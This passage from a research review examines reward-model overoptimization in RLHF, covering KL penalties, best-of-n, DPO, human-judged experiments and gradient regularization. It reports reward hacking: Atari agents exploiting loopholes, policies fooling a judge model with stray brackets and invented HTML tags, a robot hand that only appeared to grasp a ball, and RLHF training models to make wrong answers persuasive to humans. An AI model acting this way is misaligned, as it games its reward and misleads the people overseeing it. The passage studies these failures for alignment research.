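The weak-optimization argument gives the KL penalty a major role, and this experiment is the main evidence against that. The penalty acted like early stopping, in that the policy settled sooner but its gold reward at any given distance was no better. The penalty did raise the proxy's score at a given distance, as expected, because maximizing the penalized objective means finding the policy with the highest proxy score for its distance. But the higher score didn't correspond to any measurable improvement in gold reward.

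This could mislead a developer who sees only the proxy's score. The penalized run would appear to improve more per nat of KL divergence, when it had only widened the gap between score and quality. For this reason, Gao and colleagues turned the penalty off for the rest of their reinforcement learning experiments. PPO's limit on each update also slows the policy's drift, but it seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty. The researchers don't know why.

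If this result is typical, restraints may still be what keeps RLHF from going wrong, but the restraint that matters would be a limit on how far training goes. Gold reward improved at first even without a penalty, so a developer who tracked it and stopped in time would have lost nothing by leaving the penalty out.

### Ten nats of what?

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for comparable gains, and it also moved further from the initial policy before its gold reward fell. One reason is that a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. If it starts writing "do not" instead of "don't", the KL divergence rises but the answers are no better or worse.

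The proxy's score is a better basis for comparing the two methods. Even so, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning initially needed a larger rise in the proxy's score than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, though it later reached a higher peak gold reward.

The fact that a policy moved only 10 nats therefore doesn't show that optimization was weak. For best-of-n, 10 nats means choosing the best of 60,000 answers, while for PPO, some of the 10 nats may come from changes unrelated to reward. Whether a run was weakly optimized depends on where the peak lies for that method and reward model, which a developer without a gold reward usually doesn't know.

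### A prediction about fresh labels

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate what repeated feedback would be worth. Suppose a developer splits a run of total distance d into k rounds of distance d/k, and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each round. Adding up the gains gives

k · (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)) = d · (a − b · log d) + b · d · log k

The first term on the right is the gain from a single round, so the fresh labels add b · d · log k. At the distance where the gain from a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times as much. With k rounds, the peak would be k times as far out in d and k times as high.

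This prediction strongly favors the fresh-feedback explanation, but it rests on two assumptions. First, the constants a and b have to stay the same from round to round, even though later policies may write answers that are harder to judge. Second, distances in d have to add up across rounds, which matches how KL divergence grew in a single run without a penalty. Fresh labels also don't reduce the noise that lowers a.

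The logarithm is also suspect. With enough rounds, the formula predicts an unlimited gain at any distance, because each round starts where the fitted slope is infinite. The same calculation with the best-of-n formula gives a benefit of b · d² · (1 − 1/k), which can't exceed b · d² however many rounds there are. The direction of the prediction is therefore plausible, but its size comes largely from the part of the curve that the logarithmic formula describes worst. Gao and colleagues expected the prediction to hold only up to some number of rounds, and did not test it.

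### The same curve with no separate reward model

One might blame the decline on the search itself. PPO keeps sending new answers to the reward model, and sooner or later some of them get scores they don't deserve. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does no such search. It rearranges the formula for the best policy so that the policy's own probabilities supply the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

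where β is again the penalty coefficient. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the Z term cancels. A developer can then fit the policy directly to people's comparisons, without training a reward model or generating new answers.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using about 92,000 human comparisons. They tried DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β each. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat the ones in the dataset. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with loose KL constraints often did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse.

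The cause seems to be that comparisons constrain the policy too little on answers nobody compared. Suppose one labeler prefers answer A to answer B, another prefers B to A, and no one has seen answer C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, any policy that also does so fits these labels best. A policy that gives each of them 50% fits as well as one that gives each of them 0.1% and C the remaining 99.8%. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences that never appeared in training. Extremal failure can therefore arise without an optimizer that searches for high scores, simply because the data leave most of the policy's behavior undetermined.

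Policy size mattered here, though it made little difference in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference model, and its performance began to decline almost immediately. The largest resisted decline better and showed little or none under IPO. The two results may be compatible, because in DPO the policy is also the reward model. A larger policy therefore means a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models help.

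When the researchers added a correction for length, the models still overoptimized, possibly more than before, so the judge's preference for longer summaries doesn't fully explain the problem either. A developer also couldn't have spotted the problem from the training statistics. Among models of the same size, how accurately a model's implied rewards predicted human choices had no visible relation to how good its summaries were.

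Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula to their win rates, and its error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, did about as well. Their data support a rise and fall but don't establish which curve is right. People supplied the training labels but GPT-4 judged the results, so some of the decline could reflect preferences that the labelers had and GPT-4 doesn't share.

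### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they argue, the achievable gain grows like

√(min(log M, K))

Their proof imagines a large stock of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a fraction p of the answers relevant. The gain can't exceed σ√(2K), the general limit derived earlier. It also can't exceed

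σ · √(2 · log(1 + 2pM))

because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. About every other answer, the developer knows nothing, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The best of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 · log N) above the mean on average, which gives the second limit (the added 1 covers the case where no compared answer is relevant).

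Aouad and colleagues show that the limit is nearly attainable with a dataset that compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, which reveals their complete ranking. The logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so with large budgets the gain from this dataset is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. The gain grows at the same rate when the labels are noisy.

The useful KL budget is therefore about log(pM), which grows very slowly with the number of relevant comparisons. Moving K nats from the reference model means picking out answers that it gives about once in e^K tries. To identify the best of e^K candidates, a developer needs information about roughly that many. If all comparisons are relevant, a thousand of them support about 7 nats and a million support about 14. Doubling the budget requires squaring the number of relevant comparisons, and the gain then rises by only 41%,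 because it grows with the square root of the budget.

That would be a strong reason for optimization to stay weak, since buying more labels would never allow much more of it. But the theory only tells us how the budget grows, not how large it is, because nobody knows p. InstructGPT's labelers supplied at most about 1.2 million comparisons. The formula gives a budget of 14.7 nats if all of them bear on every prompt, and 4.3 nats if the number that bear on each prompt is only the number that came from a single prompt. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 6 and 10 nats, which are both between those figures.

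#### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They used a 4-billion-parameter model to write 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, paired the answers, and labeled up to 300,000 pairs with the gold model. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192 (a KL divergence of about 8 nats).

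These peaks followed √(log M) closely. With noiseless labels, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, growth proportional to M accounted for 57%, and growth proportional to √M for 80%. The fit was slightly looser with noisy labels, at around 95% to 96%, when about a third of the labels contradicted the gold reward. Results were similar when the researchers reweighted the sampled answers by the exponential formula for the best policy instead of taking the top one.

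The evidence for slow growth is convincing, but the evidence for a square root is weaker. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as the square root of log M. That isn't surprising, because between 600 and 300,000 comparisons log M only goes from 6.4 to 12.6, and over such a short range the two curves have almost the same shape. For the larger proxies, the square root fitted significantly better. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts.

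The experiment also doesn't confirm the mechanism in the proof, where a comparison gives no information about answers that weren't compared. The 128 test prompts and their answers were all new, so the proxies could succeed only by generalizing. The fraction p is a rough substitute for generalization, and the good fit doesn't show that it is the right substitute.

#### A ceiling or a fall?

Aouad and colleagues' theorem puts a ceiling on the gain, and past the ceiling extra KL divergence adds nothing but does no harm. The theorem therefore doesn't imply their warning that a developer who exceeds the budget of log(pM) risks overoptimization. The reward model in their proof can't be overoptimized, because it scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so any policy's expected gold reward equals its expected score. An answer that nobody compared gets an average score,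 so optimization doesn't push the policy toward it.

The fits don't settle the matter either, because they use only the highest point of each curve up to n = 8,192. A curve still rising at the largest n would be treated the same as one that had peaked long before. Aouad and colleagues also plot gold reward against n for the smallest proxy, trained on four different numbers of comparisons, but they don't analyze what happens past the peak.

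The proof helps to explain the declines in quality that others have measured. Scarce data alone should make the gain level off. For quality to decline, the reward model must also be overconfident, giving some unfamiliar answers higher scores than the evidence justifies. The remedy may be a reward model that gives an average score when the evidence is weak, and not necessarily a shorter training run.

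### When accurate judges train worse policies

Newer reward models are often language models that read two answers and write which is better, sometimes after reasoning about it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested such judges on creative writing. Their 32-billion-parameter gold judge was trained on Reddit votes on pairs of stories and agreed with held-out votes 79% of the time. It labeled the training data for smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which were then used to train policies with a version of DPO that collects new answers during training.

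Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on the human-written stories at every size. But policies trained with judges that gave only a verdict peaked higher in seven of eight matched comparisons. With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the reasoning judge's policy climbed to 803 on the gold judge's Elo scale, then dropped to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the policy rated 501 would lose to the version rated 803 about 85% of the time.

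Before training, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold labels 60% of the time, and afterwards 83%. The policy optimized against the trained judge had by far the higher peak, but by step 460 the policy optimized against the untrained judge was slightly ahead, at 542. So the more accurate judge was better only for a developer who stopped near the peak. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, but these results suggest that accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how well a judge withstands optimization.

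Reward models that check answers against a written list of criteria, or rubric, can fail in the same way. In one experiment, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

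### Rewards that didn't turn down

A flawed reward doesn't have to produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a reward model that adds the same constant to every true reward. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks answers perfectly, so best-of-n still picks the sampled answer with the highest true reward.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that the results of best-of-n depend on the average true quality of answers at each rank when the answers to a prompt are sorted by score. Results can get worse as n grows only if quality falls somewhere as the score rises, and for large n only the highest-scoring answers matter. At n = 64, nearly half of the chosen answers come from the top 1% of scores. A reward model could therefore rank most answers well, pass every ordinary test, and still fail at the n a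 developer has chosen.

They then looked for such failures in tasks whose answers can be checked without a gold model. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. On two sets of math problems, with 256 answers per problem and four reward models, none of the eight curves showed a statistically clear decline when the reward model was given both question and answer. The only clear decline came when the researchers gave a reward model the answers without the questions.

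This fits poorly with the strongest version of the weak-optimization account, on which quality should fall soon after the restraints loosen. For math at least, going from one sample to 256 did no clear harm, as we would expect if the reward models were accurate over a fairly wide range. Quality could still fall under stronger optimization, since a flaw that affects one answer in 10,000 will rarely appear among 256 samples, and PPO may find it when best-of-n doesn't. Huang, Block and colleagues also saw accuracy fall on grade-school math as n grew, so the answer varies with the setup.

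### What a model can't reveal as a judge

A gold model can expose only the errors it doesn't share with the proxy. If both overrate confident answers with many citations, a policy that adds citations will get a higher gold reward, and the experiment will record an improvement. Models with similar origins are likely to share errors. Gao and colleagues built all their reward models on the GPT-3 architecture, and they list correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not transfer to people.

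One of their own examples shows the problem. They asked a policy what is full of holes but still holds water, and used a small proxy to pick the best answer. The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold reward of −0.34, so here the gold reward reflected the proxy's mistake. But the best of 30,000 was about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles, and its gold reward was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, though most people would say the sponge was the better answer.

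Shared errors may also have affected the comparison between kinds of judge. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge gives verdicts without reasoning and was trained by the same method as the smaller verdict-only judges, so it may favor policies trained with those judges. The researchers caution that the ranking depends on their gold judge, and a limited follow-up with a different one was inconclusive.

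These experiments also leave out human error. With a model as the judge, they can't measure the gap that worried davidad, between what people quickly approve and what they would endorse after careful study. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. A gold model trained on feedback from the same people would have given this a high score. Adding random noise to the labels, as Aouad and colleagues did, doesn't reproduce this kind of error, because random mistakes average out with enough data, while a consistent tendency to judge by appearances remains.

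Both omissions probably make overoptimization seem milder, or seem to start later, than it would to a careful person. The bias could run the other way, though, because the gold model's scores for strange answers are also unreliable, and some could be too low.

Deliberate manipulation is the hardest case. A policy that understood what persuades language models could raise both the proxy's score and the gold reward, and the curve would show steady progress. Gao and colleagues thought this kind of failure might appear abruptly and break the earlier trend. If so, formulas fitted to policies too weak to attempt manipulation would not predict when it begins.

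## Experiments with people as the judges

People can catch mistakes that a gold model shares with the proxy, but their judgments are slow and expensive. Few experiments have asked people to judge policies at several strengths of optimization, and the main ones date from 2022 or earlier. Earlier work on video games and simulated robots showed what happens when a reward model stops learning.

### Games, robots and a frozen reward model

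In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught simulated robots to move and agents to play Atari games without showing them the true reward. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned from their choices while the agents trained against it. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward.

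The agents started with no useful behavior to stay close to, and the objective didn't penalize them for moving away from their starting point. Instead, new comparisons arrived throughout training, so the reward model kept learning about the agent's current behavior. When the researchers trained some agents using only comparisons collected at the beginning, those agents did poorly. In Pong, where the early clips had taught the reward model only part of the game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

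Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, froze the reward model at the end of a successful run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. Although the new agent had a fully trained reward model from its first step, it did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward model was still learning, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the agent found loopholes that greatly raised the reward model's score while the game score fell sharply.

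The frozen reward model had been good enough to guide another agent to success. It probably failed with the second agent because it had been corrected only for the mistakes that the first agent ran into, and the second ran into others. When the reward model kept learning, performance sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, but new comparisons could then mark the exploit as bad. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models.

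In both of these tests, the comparisons came from the game's score or the robot's true reward, not from people, so they show how a reward model can fail even when the judgments it learns from are always correct. Human judges also make errors. When Ibarz and colleagues used human contractors, agents did clearly worse in three games, partly because the contractors tried to encourage play that looked promising. Some agents got stuck repeating fruitless behavior that the contractors' choices had trained the reward model to score highly.

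These results are evidence against the strict claim that RLHF works only because the reward model is optimized weakly. The agents moved very far from where they started, and learning from comparisons still worked as long as the comparisons were recent. It is less clear whether this would hold for language models, because a chatbot's exploit may look like a good answer, whereas a game agent that exploits its reward model soon scores badly in the game.

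### Why language models got a KL penalty

When Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models, they had a reason for the KL penalty beyond the usual two. In their story tasks, labelers chose the happiest or most vividly descriptive continuation, so the reward covered only part of what the researchers wanted. They relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic by keeping the model close to the reference model.

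They also trained a policy without the penalty, using a classifier of positive product reviews as the reward. Given the opening of a love story, the policy continued with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its output varied, still produced gibberish. The policy therefore needed to be kept close to ordinary text, not just kept varied.

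With the penalty in place, the researchers let the policy move 10 nats from the original model for happy continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. When the policies were trained on 5,000 comparisons, people preferred their continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for the happy task and 86% for the descriptive one. Training on 20,000 comparisons made no clear difference. The researchers didn't ask people to judge policies at other distances, so the result doesn't show at what distance quality peaks.

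Ziegler and colleagues also tested whether it helps to collect fresh comparisons throughout training, rather than only comparisons of the original model's answers. On the story tasks, people were about evenly split between policies trained the two ways. On summaries, they preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons about two-thirds of the time. This evidence is only suggestive, because training runs varied a great deal and the researchers couldn't repeat many of them with people. The results fit the idea that fresh feedback matters more for tasks where quality is harder to capture than cheerfulness is.

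A programming mistake created an accidental experiment by reversing the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Together, the reversals kept the policy close to natural language while it pursued the lowest-rated content. Labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

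The penalty kept the output from becoming gibberish, but it did not protect against errors in the reward for ordinary, fluent text.

### The rise and fall of human preference

Stiennon and colleagues ran the most direct human test of the weak-optimization account, using summaries of Reddit posts. They trained policies against the same reward model with different KL penalties, and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with those written by the posts' authors. With weaker penalties, the reward model predicted that people would like the summaries more and more. People did at first, but then their preference fell, and eventually the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with their choices.

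OpenAI later reported that, in the settings it had studied, such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective started to decrease.

The overoptimized summaries are easy to recognize by their triple question marks and pleas such as "pls halp". One, about a 28-year-old who keeps putting off gymnastics, is a misspelled rant that ends by begging for a change. This looks like an extreme form of the smaller reward model's error with summaries that ended in an added "What should I do?" Many Reddit posts ask for advice, so including the request often improves a summary, but the policy kept adding urgency long after it had stopped helping.

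The peak was close to the distances developers used for models of that period, judging by Ziegler and colleagues' targets of 6 and 10 nats. The weak-optimization account predicts this, but the comparison is approximate because the two teams measured distance from different kinds of reference model.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of distance, because the policies with weaker penalties moved further. Gao and colleagues found that quality depended only on distance when a model was the judge. Testing this with people as judges would require policies that reached the same distance in different ways, for example one trained briefly with no penalty and another trained for longer with a strong one.

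The reward model had 1.3 billion parameters and was an earlier version than the one used for the main results, so its peak doesn't apply to RLHF in general. In the same project, Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to compare their learned reward with ROUGE, a formula that scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. People's ratings peaked sooner under ROUGE, and at a much lower level. The learned reward also failed eventually, but only after more optimization.

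### Best-of-n in WebGPT

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web to answer questions. Its developers first trained it to imitate people doing the same task, then trained a reward model on comparisons of its answers. According to the WebGPT paper, when the reward model picked the best of 64 answers from the imitation-trained model, people preferred that answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. When the model was further trained by reinforcement learning, people preferred its answers to the imitation-trained model's 58% of the time.

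OpenAI reports that even picking the best of 4 answers significantly increased human preference. We would expect this if scores are roughly normally distributed, since the best of 4 is then about 1.0 standard deviation above average and the best of 64 about 2.3. Picking the best of 4 would then give more than two-fifths of the increase in score with one-sixteenth of the samples.

OpenAI saw little overoptimization in these results but expected it farther from the original model. Choosing the best of 64 answers moves the output at most 3.2 nats from that model, well short of the 10 nats at which summaries started getting worse. WebGPT is good evidence that weak optimization can produce a real improvement, but it provides almost no evidence about how much further its developers could have optimized.

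The comparison with reinforcement learning is also hard to interpret. The developers suggested a reason for best-of-64's advantage besides its extra web browsing. The reward model had learned mostly from answers by the imitation-trained model and from best-of-n, so it may have been more reliable on those than on the answers that reinforcement learning produced. If so, some of the apparent difference between the methods came from how well the feedback covered each method's answers.

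### Chat assistants and weekly updates

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues applied RLHF to open-ended conversation at Anthropic and found that reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. This is the same shape as the limit σ√(2K), which applies to any score with light tails. The relation therefore helps predict how the reward model's score will rise, but not whether the answers are improving.

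"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (Bai et al., 2022) tested for overoptimization by splitting its human comparisons into two halves and training a separate reward model on each. It then optimized a policy against the first reward model and used the second to check the results. The two models' scores agreed closely at first, but later in training the first model's scores rose above the second's. Larger reward models were more robust.

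Any developer with enough comparisons can easily run this test. A policy that exploits a quirk of one half of the data will usually gain less under a reward model trained on the other half. But the second reward model, like a gold model, can't expose an error it shares with the first, such as one caused by a habit common to all the labelers. The gap between the scores can therefore warn of a problem, but it may understate the damage.

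Bai and colleagues also retrained their reward models and policies about once a week, using people's comparisons of answers from the latest models. In a controlled test with the same total amount of data, crowdworkers preferred the policy whose reward model was trained partly on these newer comparisons, so the improvement didn't come only from having more data.

Fresh feedback could lead to improvement for at least two reasons. New comparisons may correct errors in the reward model that the policy has begun to exploit, as in the Atari games. They also contain more good answers, which help train the reward model to distinguish good answers from very good ones. This second effect would be useful even if the policy hadn't exploited any errors, so an improvement from fresh feedback doesn't prove that overoptimization was the problem.

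### The missing modern curve

Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on current models, with people judging the same system at several KL divergences or values of n on both sides of a peak. Choi, Nam and Lee's 2026 work on predicting human gains stops at 0.1 nats, where a decline would be unlikely to appear. The direct human evidence for a rise and fall therefore comes from models much weaker than those in use today.

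Using people as judges is expensive, partly because small drops in win rate take many comparisons to detect. Suppose a policy wins 60% of comparisons at its peak and 57% after further training. Detecting that drop with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 4,200 comparisons at each of the two points. Measuring ten points this precisely would take about 42,000 comparisons, which is more than the number of prompts for which InstructGPT's labelers ranked responses. A language model can make that many comparisons in an afternoon.

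The old results could mislead in either direction. Today's reward models are larger and better trained, which should allow more optimization before human preference peaks. But today's policies are also better at writing answers that sound right. Everyone could see that "pls halp" was a failure, whereas people may have more trouble finding the mistakes in these answers. Human preference might then keep rising after the answers have started getting worse.

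### Approval and correctness

Human judges alone can't reveal the gap that worried davidad, between quick approval and considered judgment. Someone also has to check the answers.

Suppose raters approve 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model that is right half the time gets 60% approval. Training could raise this to 75% by making the model right three-quarters of the time. It could also leave accuracy at 50% and make the wrong answers persuasive enough that raters approve 60% of them, which would give the same 75%. The only way to tell which happened is to check whether the answers are correct.

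Ziegler and colleagues found such a gap in their summaries. Labelers preferred the trained policy's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. The researchers found this worrying because the policy mostly copied. It took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers even slightly preferred a cruder form of copying, the first three sentences of the source, to the policy's summaries.

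The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and copying is quick to check, so labelers who worked quickly had a good reason to favor them. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset themselves, they judged 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on example summaries. The labelers' shortcut had therefore made the summaries more accurate, but the researchers had wanted a different kind of summary.

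The restraints on optimization couldn't have prevented the copying, because the original model already copied some of the time and training only had to make it do so more often. Fresh feedback didn't prevent it either, and may have made it worse, since labeling during training left less time for quality control and the researchers didn't notice and correct the labelers' habit. They concluded that data quality was probably what limited their results.

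In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge answers to questions about long stories and solutions to programming problems, then compared the verdicts with the known correct answers. RLHF made the models more convincing but no more accurate. People's rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the stories and 18 on the programs. A 2026 critique from ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, attributes much of this to the setup. The code cut the stories so short that the policy couldn't have determined the right answer to about 87% of the questions, and the reward model didn't see the stories at all. Training could therefore reward little besides a plausible argument.

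The critics reran one version of the story task with a newer model, the full stories and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text, but their follow-up doesn't fully support that. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but something else must have contributed to the original decline. The critics also didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming models. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF. Settling that would take another study with human judges, in which the policy and the reward model can both read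 the whole story.

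## Experiments that change the restraints or the reward model

A strict reading of the claim that RLHF works only because optimization is weak implies that loosening the restraints does harm whatever the reward. Researchers have tested this by changing the restraints or the reward while keeping the rest of the training the same. They judged the results with other models or answer keys rather than people, so they could miss a flaw that a judging model shares with the reward.

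### Training without a KL penalty

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to follow instructions with no penalty, an ordinary KL penalty, *reference resets*, or *gradient regularization*. Reference resets keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. Gradient regularization drops the KL penalty and favors policies whose score barely changes when their parameters change a little. GPT-4.1-Nano labeled the comparisons used to train the reward model, then judged how often each policy's answers beat the reference answers in the dataset.

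| | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Without a penalty, the two smaller models gained almost nothing, and the largest gained about two-thirds as much as it did with the KL penalty. These runs were still restrained, because the researchers stopped every run early based on its win rate during training. The KL penalty added between 4 and 9 points to what early stopping achieved alone. It should have added little if it only made a policy settle sooner, as Gao and colleagues found.

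Two differences between the studies might explain this. Gao and colleagues' runs had PPO's limit on each update, which has no effect in Ackermann and colleagues' setup because they use each batch of answers for a single update. Ackermann and colleagues also tried several strengths of each penalty and kept the best, which gave the runs with a penalty an advantage over the run without one. Still, their result is strong evidence that the KL penalty can do more than early stopping. Gradient regularization without the KL penalty did better at every size, which shows that the penalty is also replaceable.

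The starting model and the reward model seem to have mattered more than the choice of restraint. The researchers ran the whole process three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a new starting model and reward model each time. The win rate with a KL penalty ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty each time, but by no more than 3.2 percentage points. Its advantage was clearest when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate reward model, reference resets did best, at 42.4%.

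A second experiment isolates the effect of the reward better. The task was grade-school math, where researchers can check the results against an answer key. In one version, a program checked the answers during training. In the other, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters saw the correct solution and rated each answer from 1 to 5. Both versions also gave some reward for formatting.

| Accuracy on new problems | Program, 0.5B policy | Program, 1.5B policy | Model as judge, 0.5B policy | Model as judge, 1.5B policy |
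|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When a program checked the answers, removing the KL penalty did no harm and improved the smaller policy. When a model judged the answers, removing the penalty left the larger policy far worse than it had started. Policies trained without the penalty had learned to exploit the judge model by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Both versions used the same policies and problems, so the need for a restraint came from the reward.

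A better judge could also partly replace a restraint. A policy trained with gradient regularization on the 1.5-billion-parameter judge did about as well as an unregularized policy trained on a 4-billion-parameter judge. The two runs took almost the same time, 84 and 88 minutes.

### Why a flat region might be safer

Gradient regularization subtracts a multiple of the squared size of the score's gradient from the training objective. The gradient measures how quickly the score changes as the parameters change, so the penalty steers training away from narrow peaks, where a small change in the policy would greatly lower the score.

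Ackermann and colleagues argue that a reward model is most likely to be wrong at narrow peaks. Two answers that differ only by a few stray brackets must be close in true quality, so if the reward model scores them several points apart, it must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy on a broad plateau seldom produces such pairs, because small changes to its answers hardly change their scores.

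They turn this into a lower limit on the reward model's error. Let D be the most that true quality can differ between two answers this similar, and let P be the probability that two answers drawn from the policy are this similar but have scores more than K points apart. Then the reward model's extra loss, compared with a perfect one, is at least

2 · (σ(K) − σ(D))² · P

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), as in the Bradley-Terry formula. If D is 0.2 and K is 3, the limit is 0.32 · P. A policy for which half of all pairs were like this would therefore have a reward model with an extra loss of at least 0.16, when guessing at random gives a total loss of 0.69.

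The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise. Text generation doesn't fit that assumption, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof. On Reddit summaries, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, the size of the gradient, the narrowness of the peak and the reward model's error on the policy's current answers fell together late in each stage of training. In one run with strong gradient regularization, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers than it had been on the starting model's. This never happened in the runs with a KL penalty or reference resets.

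Unlike keeping the policy close to a reference model, gradient regularization lets it move any distance, provided the reward model is still accurate where it ends up. But some reward model errors are broad and flat. If a reward model adds half a point for every flattering sentence, for example, there is no narrow peak to avoid. The researchers acknowledge that gradient regularization could lead a policy into such a region, though they did not see this happen in their experiments.

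### Same target, different quality

Reference resets pose a puzzle for any account that depends only on how strong the optimization is. If training reaches the optimum before every reset, the policy after k stages is

π_k(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y) / β)

The optimum after k stages is the same as for a single stage with the penalty coefficient divided by k. Five stages at β = 0.3 therefore have the same optimal policy as one stage at β = 0.06, and with enough resets the original reference model barely restrains the policy.

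Ackermann and colleagues compared these two settings on the summaries. The proxy scores were about the same, as the formula predicts, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. No fixed β did as well as resets, and neither did lowering β in steps during training, though that came closer. Resets raised the win rate of a model with 1 billion parameters from 62% to 78%. They raised it by 8 and 16 points for two of the other three models and made no real difference for the strongest.

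So two runs can reach the same score on the same reward model and give answers of different quality. The researchers attribute the difference to gradient regularization that occurs by itself when training continues after the score levels off. Whatever the cause, the result weakens the idea that optimization pressure alone determines when RLHF fails.

### How far reinforcement learning moves on its own

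A policy trained without a KL penalty may still stay close to the original model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to imitation of example answers, using a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on math, science questions and tool use. At similar accuracy on the new task, the model trained by reinforcement learning had moved much less from the original and kept nearly all its other skills, while the model trained by imitation lost some of them.

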